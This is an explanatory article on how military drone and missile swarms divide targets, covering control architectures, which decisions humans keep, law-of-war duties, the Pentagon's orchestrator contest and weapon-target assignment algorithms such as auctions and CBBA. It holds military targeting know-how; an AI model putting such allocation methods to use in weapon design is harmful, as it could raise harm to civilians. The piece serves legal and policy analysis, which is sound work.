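# How drone and missile swarms divide targets among themselves, and what the human decides

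## The decisions inside a swarm attack

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles or munitions, called units, that exchange information and adjust to one another while carrying out a shared task. A person issues the tasking, the order that sets the goal, limits and priorities. Software aboard the units then works out where each one flies, which part of an area it searches and, in some systems, which object it strikes. Swarms of a few drones have flown in combat in Ukraine, and other armed forces are experimenting with them. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, reported in September 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of trials with a swarm of eight aircraft.

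Swarm systems differ greatly in how much people leave to the software, and the word "swarm" does not indicate how much. An attack involves several separate decisions, and commanders can make some themselves and leave others to the software.

### What counts as a swarm

States and engineers have not agreed on a definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, proposed "multi-robot systems within which robots coordinate their actions" towards a common goal. Some experts accept two units as a swarm, while others require at least 40. Coordination defines a swarm, whatever its size, so several kinds of group that people often call swarms do not qualify.

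Some attacks described as swarms are salvos of missiles or drones with preset targets. Iran sent more than 100 drones towards Israel in June 2025, among them the Shahed, a cheap one-way attack drone that receives its whole route before launch. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that the drones could not adjust their course to events on the battlefield. If defenders shoot one down, the rest keep to their routes, and its target escapes unless the planners sent a second drone there. *The New Salvo War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still uses the term "Shahed swarms" when describing Russian attack waves, which grew from an average of about 100 munitions in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025.

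A group of drones can look well coordinated when each has its own pilot, but it is the pilots who adjust to one another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy that media reports called a swarm. Operators were controlling the drones remotely, and one expert called it "a mass coordinated attack, not a 'swarm'".

At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a choreographed light show, and an external computer commanded every one of them. Official usage of the word "swarm" is no more reliable than the press's. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts light shows among the missions of drone swarms in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023).

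Some specialists define a swarm more narrowly. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, don't count any group that follows a leader drone, or 100 drones under a single operator. By that standard, they had seen no true swarm anywhere. (Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software they recommend.) *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, also describes current technology mainly as one operator directing many platforms, and finds no swarming on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Much of the disagreement over whether swarms exist yet is about what the word means. The wider definition is more useful for judging an attack because it separates two questions that the strict one merges: whether the units coordinate at all, and what directs the coordination.

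Video of an attack will rarely answer either question. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air-power centre, states that an observer cannot tell whether coordinated movement comes from collective intelligence or from some other means of control.

### Four munitions and three vehicles

In a simple invented example, an air-defence unit has three vehicles, A, B and C. A commander wants them destroyed and values them at 10, 6 and 5. These values are the commander's judgement of how much each vehicle matters relative to the others. Four identical munitions are available. Each can attack once and has a 0.6 chance of destroying the vehicle it attacks, regardless of which vehicle that is and what the other munitions do.

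With four munitions and three vehicles, one munition is spare, and a person or a machine has to decide where it goes. If a munition fails on the way, the targets may need to be divided again. The US Air Force tested something similar in 2021, when it dropped four guided bombs together in a series of trials. According to Scientific American, the bombs communicated to determine which of them would hit which target.

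Suppose for now that munitions 1 and 2 are heading for A, munition 3 for B and munition 4 for C.

### What directs the coordination

A central planner is one computer, on the ground or aboard one of the units, that collects reports from all the units and gives each its task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the arrangement to air traffic control, where all coordination runs through the control centre and pilots follow its instructions. If munition 3 drops out, the planner can move munition 2 from A to B, provided its messages still get through. Losing the planner is far worse, because nothing else coordinates the units. Designers can limit the damage with a rule that passes control to another unit, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. This works only if that unit carries the necessary equipment.

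In a leader-follower swarm, a leader flies with the group and directs the units assigned to it. A large swarm can have several leaders, each with its own squad. Suppose munition 1 leads munition 2, and munition 3 leads munition 4. If munition 4 fails, munition 3 is the only one left in its squad to attack both B and C. The spare munition is in the other squad, so the two leaders would have to communicate to reassign it. If munition 3 fails instead, munition 4 continues towards C, waits for a new leader or abandons its attack, depending on the design. The other squad is unaffected. One unit's mistake can also spread to the units following it. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a Russian attack drone that takes its place in a queue by watching the coloured wings of the drones ahead. If it loses sight of the drone in front, it may jump the queue,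 and its followers may go with it.

Decentralised coordination has no single planner. Each unit runs its own copy of the program and exchanges messages with the others until they settle on a division of the work, often through a procedure that resembles a vote or an auction. The swarm does not depend on any one unit. If munition 3 stops transmitting, the remaining three can apply the same rule to the same information and all assign munition 2 to target B.

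This resilience has drawbacks. The Modern War Institute at West Point calls communication between the drones the key characteristic of a swarm, and therefore an obvious target for disruption. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find that a group with a central controller is easier to cripple but also easier to predict, whereas an operator who broadcasts a goal to a decentralised swarm may not know in advance which unit will do what. Prediction is hardest under emergent coordination, the last control model listed in War on the Rocks, in which units simply react to one another, as birds in a flock do. Real systems can mix these arrangements, for example by following a leader along the route and dividing the targets by auction on arrival.

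### Seven decisions

None of this yet tells anyone what the humans decided. For that it helps to take the attack apart.

1. The goal: what the attack is for. In the example, it is to put the air-defence unit out of action.
2. The area and the time: where the munitions may operate, and for how long. When the US Air Force tested a swarm of 103 very small drones, planners first asked for a flight plan for each and had to get used to drawing a box instead, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount.
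3. The target class: the category of objects open to attack, such as air-defence vehicles, as opposed to lorries or buildings.
4. The specific target: this vehicle, A, standing at this spot, and not some other object that seems to belong to the same class.
5. The unit that takes it: munition 2 and not munition 3. Engineers call this target allocation.
6. The moment of engagement: when a munition begins its final attack, and whether it must wait for a person's approval first.
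7. Whether to abort: calling the strike off after launch, for instance because an ambulance has pulled up next to B.

For each of these decisions, a person can decide, set limits within which software decides, or approve what software proposes. The decisions don't always come in this order, and the same person doesn't always make them all. A headquarters may set the goal and the area hours ahead, while an operator approves each engagement. The commander's values of 10, 6 and 5 also affect the later decisions, because software that divides the munitions will send the spare one wherever those values make it most useful.

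### Choosing the target and choosing the unit

When a swarm divides targets, decentralised coordination always covers decision 5, the choice of unit, but not necessarily decision 4, the choice of the object to be struck. People often confuse the two in public debate, partly because phrases such as "the drones divide the targets among themselves" can describe either.

In some attacks, the swarm decides only which unit goes to which target. For example, an officer studies images of A, B and C, concludes that all three are air-defence vehicles and orders an attack on them. The munitions then work out which one attacks which vehicle. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe this division, in which a human operator decides which target to attack and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm picks the unit by such things as proximity and payload. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe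 a similar arrangement in Ukraine, where software helps work out which drone is best placed to continue, and the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. In the example, a person has looked at A and judged what it is, so it matters little to the people near A whether munition 2 or munition 3 arrives, at least when the munitions are identical.

Suppose instead that the officer names only a class of target and an area, with an order to destroy any air-defence vehicles in a valley within the next hour. The munitions search the valley, compare what their sensors detect with a stored description, list A, B and C as targets, and divide the list among themselves, all without a person having looked at any of them. If the software mistakes a farm vehicle for a fourth target, it adds that vehicle to the list. The allocation procedure treats it like any other entry, so a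 munition is sent at the farmer even if the procedure works perfectly.

Fink and Westlake develop software for Swarmer, a supplier to Ukraine's forces. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, describes a different task, in which ten drones go to an area that holds tanks or electronic-warfare systems, with orders to find and strike them. He denies that the drones decide independently what to do, because they work within priorities that people have set, and he holds the person who assigns the task responsible for making sure that no civilians are there. His account is fair for decisions 1 to 3. But nobody in his scenario has picked out a particular tank before launch, so the drones make decision 4 unless an operator confirms each find. Whether the person who defined the search area has nonetheless "selected" the target is legally disputed.

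Software can also choose the specific target for a drone that is not part of a swarm. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a single Swedish drone did this within limits that people had drawn on a map. Bates and Quick imagine a battle in which each of the Blue side's 500 drones autonomously targets a nearby enemy. They do not call Blue a swarm, because its drones do not assign targets jointly. Knowing whether a weapon belongs to a swarm is therefore not enough to determine whether a person chose its target.

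### Why armed forces want it

The most obvious reason to have one operator supervise many drones is a shortage of people. The Straits Times reports that even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a preset path. Training does not keep pace with that need. According to RUSI, Ukraine trains 5,000 operators in a year, and the British Army has several hundred tactical drone operators. If one operator can supervise ten drones, the same crews can operate many more drones.

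Jamming is another reason to let units coordinate among themselves. A drone that depends on its pilot's radio link is of little use once the enemy blocks that link, whereas units that coordinate over short-range connections may be able to continue. The advantage is limited because a defender can try to disrupt those connections too.

Speed matters most when many targets appear at once. A Ukrainian operator cited in The Straits Times calls one such system highly effective at stopping massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones. In that system, the operator still identifies the targets and gives the order to strike.

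These motives are not all reasons to delegate the same decisions. A commander short of operators gains a good deal from handing over decision 5 alone. Jamming affects the choice of target, the moment of engagement and the power to abort, because a person who has lost contact with the drones cannot confirm a target or call off a strike. An army that expects to lose its links therefore has a reason to let software make these decisions as well. Otherwise, it has to accept that the drones will sometimes return or crash without attacking.

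### The rules that apply

The law of war governs a swarm attack like any other. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) notes that many people doubt armed forces can comply with the law when they use swarms. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three rules that matter most.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

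The proportionality rule forbids attacking a lawful target when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are lawful, and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

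In the example, distinction depends on whether A really is an air-defence vehicle. Proportionality depends on who is near it when the munition arrives, and they may not be the people who were there when the officer looked. If a bus stops beside A while munition 2 is on its way, the duty to call off the strike can be met only if there is a way to notice the bus and turn the munition away.

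## Setting the task: what a human order fixes and what it leaves open

The wording of an officer's order to destroy the air-defence unit determines how many of the seven decisions people make. The five orders below run from the most restrictive to the least.

| Kind of order | Example | What the officer has decided | What the swarm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named target for each unit | "1 and 2 attack A, 3 attacks B, 4 attacks C." | Goal, area and time, target class, specific targets, units | None of these |
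| A list of named targets | "Destroy A, B and C." | Goal, area and time, target class, specific targets | Which unit takes which target |
| A formation the officer has identified | "Destroy the air-defence unit at the crossroads." | Goal, area and time, the group to attack | Which vehicles belong to the group, and which unit takes which |
| A target class within an area and a time | "Destroy any air-defence vehicles in the valley within the next hour." | Goal, area and time, target class | Specific targets and units |
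| A desired effect | "Keep the valley safe for our helicopters until noon." | Goal, and roughly the area and time | Target class, specific targets and units |

The table omits the moment of engagement and the power to abort because an army can add rules on both to any of these orders. For instance, it can require an operator to approve every final attack on a class of target, or let munitions with individually named targets attack without further approval.

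The orders also differ in what the officer knows when giving them. If each munition is assigned a named target, the officer has seen targets A, B and C and knows where they were when the picture was taken and which munition will go to each. The munitions have no targets to divide, although they may still coordinate their timing. As with a preset salvo, the drawback is that if munition 3 is assigned to B and fails, B survives.

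An officer who lists vehicles A, B and C as targets knows as much about them as one who assigns a munition to each, but doesn't know which munition will reach which vehicle. This matters if one munition carries a larger warhead, because the swarm might send it to the vehicle closest to people's homes unless the order rules that out.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of order a swarm received. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes a Pentagon test of 8 January 2026, in which a leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said that a human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts can be true only if the leader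 merely located tanks that the operator had already chosen.

When the officer names a formation, the officer knows about the group as a whole. Intercepted radio traffic may have shown that an air-defence unit is at the crossroads, even though no one has examined each vehicle there. The software then has to work out which vehicles belong to the unit. A military ambulance, or a farmer's lorry waiting to cross, may stand as close to A as B does.

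An officer who names only a class of target can know the terrain, the enemy forces likely to be there and how much civilian traffic to expect at that hour. The officer doesn't know how many targets there are, where they are or who is beside them, so any judgement about harm to civilians has to cover the whole valley.

An officer who orders an effect, such as making a valley safe for helicopters, may know little beyond the intended result. The software could attack radar vehicles, the headquarters that directs them or the power station that supplies the headquarters, and these targets raise very different legal questions. The officer can narrow the order by allowing the swarm to attack only air-defence vehicles, and only north of a river. It then becomes an order for a target class within an area.

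### From words to settings

Software cannot compare the phrase "air-defence vehicles in the valley" with what a sensor detects. A person or another program first has to turn the phrase into settings. Engineers may have chosen some of these settings months before the battle, so the officer who gave the order may never see them. Any of the settings can be wrong even if the order was sound.

The target class becomes a target profile, the stored description that sensor data must match before an object counts as a target. Suppose the developers built the profile from images of vehicles with their radar masts raised. The munitions may then fail to recognise B, whose crew has folded the mast for driving, and mistake a lorry with a crane for a target. Even a very good profile covers only what sensors can detect, so it would not show that friendly troops captured C this morning.

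Recognition software usually scores how well an object matches the profile, say from 0 to 1. The confidence threshold is the lowest score at which the munition accepts a match. The share of accepted objects that are real targets also depends on how many civilian vehicles are present, so a threshold of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten objects on the target list will be air-defence vehicles. Suppose the valley holds the three air-defence vehicles and 200 civilian ones, and that at this threshold the software accepts 90% of the real targets and 1% of the civilian vehicles. On average, it will list 2.7 real targets and 2 civilian vehicles, so more than four in ten entries will be wrong. On a test range without civilian traffic, the same software would list no civilian vehicles. A higher threshold would remove some of the false entries but miss more of the real targets. The officer's order does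 not specify how to balance the two.

Value weights express the commander's priorities as numbers. A staff officer who typed 10, 6 and 2 instead of the commander's 10, 6 and 5 would keep the ranking "A first, then B, then C" but change which vehicles are attacked. With 10, 6 and 5, software designed to destroy as much value as possible sends one munition to each vehicle and the fourth to A. With 10, 6 and 2, it sends two to A, two to B and none to C, because a second attack on B is now worth more than a first attack on C.

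Boundaries limit where and when the munitions may operate. *Squads vs Swarms*, a white paper from the British defence company Roke, treats them as necessary to keep a swarm's behaviour from getting out of control. When an officer says "the valley", the software receives a shape on a map, and a rectangle drawn around the valley may include a village street beyond the ridge. The boundary may also apply only to the target's position, so that a vehicle just inside the line can be attacked even if a house stands ten metres away on the other side. Time limits can also go wrong. If "within the next hour" runs from launch and the launch slips by 40 minutes, the munitions may still be attacking when the evening traffic starts.

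A limit of two units per target can still allow more than two munitions to hit one vehicle, because the software applies the limit to each entry on its target list. If two munitions observe A from different sides and record slightly different positions, A may appear on the list twice, and all four munitions can attack it without breaking the rule. People near A would then face twice the explosive force the officer had considered, and nothing would attack B or C.

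Conditions for stopping have to refer to something the munitions can observe. "Stop when the air-defence unit is out of action" might become "stop when its radar signals cease", in which case a crew can end the attack by switching off the radar. If the munitions continue until nothing matches the target profile, a burning wreck may attract another munition. An instruction to hold off if civilians appear achieves nothing when the software can recognise only vehicles. Somebody also has to decide what a munition does when it loses contact, which the officer's order probably did not cover.

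### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon wants troops to be able to give such orders in plain language. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which works with technology companies, launched a contest to develop an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The unit ran the contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, successor to a programme for buying drones in large numbers. The contest offered up to $100 million in awards, with immediate follow-on contracts for companies that performed well (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

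Companies had until 25 January to apply. According to the guidance that Breaking Defense quotes, those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days of being notified, then complete increasingly difficult stages, called sprints, over six months. A company that failed one sprint could not enter the next. ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes five phases, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. Later phases call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination". These phrases are vague, but The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes them to include finding and engaging targets. On that reading, the contest progresses from moving vehicles to making the decisions that matter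 most in law.

Competitors also had to supply software only, according to the trade publication NextGen Defense. The software had to work with existing vehicles, run without access to the cloud and keep the fleet within constraints that the operator sets. Because jamming or terrain may cut the operator off from the vehicles, the guidance called for a realistic display of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

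Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they were worried about building generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, into weapons. According to The Decoder, they think such models should translate commands but not control the drones' behaviour. OpenAI, a partner in two of the winning bids, accepted a limit of this kind. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI's technology would only turn voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or exercise targeting authority. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working together on the entire project.

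Anthropic also applied, but the Pentagon did not select it. According to a person quoted by ThePrint, the company proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, without autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. It thought the project was compatible with its opposition to fully autonomous weapons because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. Coordinating the fleet goes further than translation, so companies that all rule out AI targeting may still disagree about which other tasks to allow.

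Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone swarm contest after winning a place in it. Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company notified the government on 11 February, after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to a longer version of the report in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. A spokesperson said that Google wanted to concentrate on projects where its models are most effective, and did not answer questions about the review. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that ethical concerns played a part.

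The contest has taken longer than the planned six months. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress but named no winners. It will publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, adds that evaluators ran live tests and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload. Neither account gives figures on how often the software got an order wrong. In October an official announced that a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare would absorb one of the organisers, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

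### When translation becomes decision

The effect of restricting a language model to translation depends on the order. One of the sample commands in the guidance is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Translating it requires knowing which five vehicles are meant and what the formation looks like, and any competent reader would reach much the same result.

Another sample order tells vehicles to hold position, conserve battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The translator has to define what counts as a threat, which amounts to choosing a target profile. It also has to specify what the vehicles do when a threat crosses the line, because the order ends the waiting without authorising an attack. If the model adds an attack, it makes a decision that the commander did not make. OpenAI's limit therefore keeps its technology out of targeting only if a person or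 another part of the system supplies the target profile and the permission to attack.

Orders can also contradict themselves. AI Spectrum India, a technology site, gives an example in which the orchestrator is asked to scan a coastline, prioritize fast-moving objects, keep radio silence, avoid a certain zone and report back within minutes. Vehicles that keep radio silence may have no way to report. A human would probably ask which instruction matters more, but software that does not ask has to pick one.

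Some products do more than translate orders. Scout AI, an American company, says in a press release that once one aircraft has identified the target, its Fury Orchestrator redirects other vehicles and autonomously arranges the actions that follow, while a human supervises. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software can itself be an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator, and CSIS would apply this test to the software that commands munitions as well as to the munitions. A program that turns "left" into a heading would clearly not count as an autonomous weapon under this test, but one that decides what counts as a threat and sends munitions at it without anyone's approval would. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the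 directive within 90 days.

### The comparison with commander's intent

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the contest opened, wanted orchestrators to let people "work the way they already command", by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities. Officers do command people this way. They explain an operation's purpose and the result it should achieve, which soldiers call the commander's intent, and leave much of the method to their subordinates.

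Assigning targets to a swarm is in some respects like giving orders to soldiers. A commander who tells a company to hold a bridge doesn't know which soldier will watch which window, just as an officer who lists targets A, B and C doesn't know which munition will attack B. Soldiers and swarms can both carry on when the radio fails, because they already have the goal and the limits. Soldiers misunderstand orders too, and unlike software, they can cross a boundary out of anger or exhaustion.

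The comparison is weaker when an order has gaps. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to destroy air-defence vehicles in the valley and finds B parked in the yard of a small clinic. She will realise that the commander probably did not know about the clinic. Recognition software that has only a profile, a threshold and a boundary will treat B like any other match, unless a developer has added a rule for clinics. A language model has far more general knowledge and might detect the problem if it received the images. But a model used only to translate the order runs before the munitions reach the valley, so it would not receive their images.

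The lieutenant can also question the order or point out that it makes no sense. Designers can give machines a limited version of this ability, and Roke recommends that members of a robotic team ask humans for help where necessary. But a machine will ask only when something triggers the question, and if the software gives a tractor a confident score of 0.95, nothing will. The demands of combat also discourage questions. Breaking Defense describes the goal as an orchestrator that adapts its plan without stopping to ask the human for new instructions, and Roke warns that nobody will want to work with machines that constantly need their help.

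If the lieutenant attacks the clinic knowing that the attack is unlawful, a court can try her, and her orders will not necessarily excuse her. She knows this when she decides whether to go ahead. No court can try a munition, and only the people who give the order, build the system or supervise it can refuse because the order is criminal.

An unclear order causes more trouble when it goes to munitions with the same software and settings, because they are likely to all apply it in the same wrong way. Lieutenants may interpret the order differently from one another, and their disagreement can alert the commander to the problem.

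According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), the task is to subordinate drones to a human, "or at least to human judgment", and the second phrase is closer to US policy. An officer can exercise that judgment in the order and then have no further part in the attack. Much then depends on whether the machine interprets the order as the officer meant it.

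### Checking that the machine has understood

On a military radio network, the person who receives an important order often repeats it so that the sender can correct mistakes. An orchestrator can do the same, on a screen or aloud. This catches misheard words, such as "D" for "B" or "fifty" for "fifteen". Such errors are a danger on a noisy battlefield, and Breaking Defense thought voice control was probably the project's biggest challenge.

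The check is worth much less if the software only rephrases the officer's sentence, because a language model can do that perfectly while the munitions load the wrong map boundary. The software should instead compose its reply from the settings the munitions will use. Even then, the reply may repeat the officer's term "air-defence vehicles" when the profile matches a different set of objects from the one the officer meant.

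A drone's acknowledgement of an order confirms that the order arrived, but not that the drone has targeted the right object. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a hypothetical case in which a group of underwater drones receives an order with an authorisation code. One of them acknowledges the order, arms its warhead and attacks.

A preview shows the plan on a map, with the search area, the routes and a line from each munition to its target. The officer can see that the rectangle covers the village, or that C has no munition. This is a good check on the initial division when the order lists named targets. If the order gives a class of target instead, the preview has no real targets to show, because the munitions have not found any yet. The software can fill the valley with simulated vehicles, but if it simply labels them as air-defence vehicles, the preview does not test how well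 the profile recognises real ones.

Automatic checks have a similar weakness. NextGen Defense reports that Scout AI's Fury verifies mission plans before it assigns roles. This can catch a plan that breaks the rules in the settings, but if the settings are wrong, a plan that follows them will still pass.

Testers learn more from awkward cases. Before an operation, they can run recorded images of tractors, cranes and ambulances through the profile and see which it accepts. They can also run a trial to see what the munitions do if a bus stops beside A. An officer in the middle of a battle won't have time for this and has to rely on earlier tests, perhaps done in a valley with different traffic.

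A preview shows only the plan at launch. If munition 3 fails a minute later, the others may adopt a new plan that the officer has never seen.

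## Dividing targets among the units: the allocation methods

Once the swarm has a list of targets, software has to work out which munition goes to which target. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have studied it since the 1950s. Their solutions include simple arithmetic, auctions held over the radio and, recently, language models.

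### The weapon-target assignment problem

The usual aim is to leave as little enemy value standing as possible. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give each target j a value Vⱼ. The chance that unit i destroys target j is pᵢⱼ, so the chance that it fails is 1 − pᵢⱼ. A target survives only if every unit sent to it fails. The problem is to choose the pairings that minimise the expected surviving value:

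Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

The product (Π) covers the units sent to target j, and the sum (Σ) covers all the targets. A target that no unit attacks keeps its full value.

In the running example, targets A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 5, and each of the four munitions has a 0.6 chance of success. One way to divide the munitions is to assign them one at a time, each to the target where it would add the most expected destruction.

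| Target | Value | First munition adds | Second munition adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 6 | 3.6 | 1.44 |
| C | 5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

A second munition on the same target adds less than the first because it matters only if the first one fails. The largest number in the table is 6.0, so the first munition goes to A. The next two go to B (3.6) and C (3.0). The fourth goes to A again, because the 2.4 it adds there is the largest remaining gain. The expected total is 15.0 out of a possible 21, which leaves 6.0 standing.

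Ahuja and colleagues note that this method, called maximum marginal return, always finds the best division when the weapons are identical. It can miss the best division when the weapons differ.

Suppose the staff learn that B carries the unit's only long-range radar, and they raise its value from 6 to 11. A first munition at B now adds 6.6 and a second adds 2.64. The software sends one munition each to B, A and C, then compares a second attack on B (2.64) with a second attack on A (2.4). The spare munition moves from A to B, and the expected total is 18.24 out of 26. The people near B now face two warheads instead of one because the staff changed B's value, although no one directly assigned the second munition to B.

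The spare munition goes to A when B's value is below 10 and to B when it is above 10. An officer who thinks of these values as rough impressions of importance may not realise that moving B's value from 9.9 to 10.1 can double the explosive force at one spot.

The figure of 15.0 is an average over many imagined attacks. In the original example, the chance of destroying all three vehicles is about 30%. That chance would be the same if the spare munition went to B or C, so a commander who cared only about destroying all three would have no reason to prefer A. The software sends it to A because somebody set it to maximize expected value.

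Multiplying the chances of failure also assumes that the munitions fail independently. If both munitions sent to A run the same software and one decoy fools them both, the second adds nothing, but the formula still counts it as adding 2.4.

The formula doesn't account for civilians either. Some versions subtract an amount for each munition used. If that amount were 2.5 in the example, the fourth munition would stay unused, because it would contribute only 2.4. A designer could add a penalty for targets near houses in the same way, but the software would then trade that penalty against the value of the target, at a rate that somebody had to choose.

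### Why large problems are hard

If the four munitions differ, because one is closer to A and another carries a larger warhead, there are 81 ways to assign each to one of the three targets, and a computer can check them all. With 20 different munitions and 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶ ways, far too many to check one by one.

In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly in every case. Software can still often solve a particular case, or come very close. Ahuja and colleagues tested their methods on invented data because real data are classified. Finding the best division for 80 weapons and 80 targets took about 16 hours. A method that did not guarantee the best answer came within 0.0003% of it in less than a fifth of a second.

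Exact methods have since become much faster. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) report exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours. Their method can handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. The number of combinations is therefore rarely the main obstacle for a swarm of a few dozen drones.

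The larger difficulty is that no unit starts with all the information. Munition 3 has data on its own position, fuel and sensors, but not on munition 1's. The munitions could send all their data to one computer, but that computer would be a central planner, with the weaknesses described earlier. They could instead share all their data with each other and each run the same calculation. But Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that agreeing on a common picture first takes considerable time and often a lot of data. The delay can be severe on a slow radio link.

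### Auctions

In an auction, the units exchange bids instead of all their measurements. Each unit scores a task by the target's value, its own chance of success, and the distance and fuel needed to get there. It announces the score as its bid, and the highest bid wins. If munition 1 bids 6.5 for A and munition 2 bids 6.0, munition 1 gets A without having to report whether distance, fuel or a better sensor made the difference.

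The bids don't involve money. Because all the units run software with a common goal, designers don't have to worry about deliberately inflated bids, as they would with human bidders. A unit can still bid too high by mistake, for example if its software overestimates its chance of success, and then win tasks that another unit would do better.

In the simplest kind of auction, every bid has to reach an auctioneer, a single unit or computer that announces the winners. Nguyen and colleagues describe a variant in which the units first pick as manager the one with the highest suitability score for the task. The other units apply to the manager, which selects a team. The group no longer needs a permanent auctioneer, but it still depends on the temporary manager.

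Some weapons avoid duplicate attacks without using an auction. Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, can follow a fixed order of priority when fired in salvoes, according to The Straits Times.

### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes two well-known, related methods for allocating tasks without an auctioneer. In the consensus-based auction algorithm, each unit takes at most one task, while the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) lets each unit take a list of tasks, called a bundle. Researchers still use CBBA as the standard benchmark for new methods.

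The munitions in the example can attack only once, so a different job shows better how the lists work. Suppose two camera drones have to inspect a mill, a quarry and a ford before the attack, and each can visit at most two places. Each drone stores five things:

- its bundle, the tasks it has claimed, in the order it added them
- its route, the order in which it will carry them out
- the highest bid it has received or made for each task
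- the unit that made each of those bids
- the time of its latest information about each of the other units

The drones then alternate between two phases. In the first, each drone builds its bundle without communicating with the other. It calculates how much each available task would add to its total score, rules out any task for which it can't beat the highest bid on record, and adds the best remaining task to its bundle. It repeats this until the bundle is full or it can't win any more tasks.

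Suppose drone 1 scores 9 for the mill and claims it first. Flying straight to the quarry would score 8, but going to the mill first makes the drone late, so claiming the quarry next adds only 6 to its bundle. Drone 2, which is nearer the mill, claims the mill (10) and the ford (4).

In the second phase, the drones exchange their records and settle conflicts. Both have claimed the mill, and drone 2's bid of 10 beats drone 1's 9, so drone 1 removes the mill from its bundle. It also has to remove the quarry, although no other drone outbid it there, because it computed its bid of 6 assuming it would visit the mill first. When a unit loses a task, it releases every task it added afterwards.

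The drones return to the first phase. Drone 1 can now fly straight to the quarry, so it bids 8 and wins. Adding the ford would score it only 3, which doesn't beat drone 2's bid of 4. The next exchange changes nothing, and the auction ends with drone 1 going to the quarry and drone 2 to the mill and the ford. The total score is 22.

With more than two drones, much of the information is second-hand. Drone 1 may receive a report from drone 2 that drone 3 has claimed the mill, and one from drone 4 that drone 3 hasn't. Drone 1 can use the time records to identify the newer report. If the times don't resolve the contradiction, it can erase the entry and wait for new bids.

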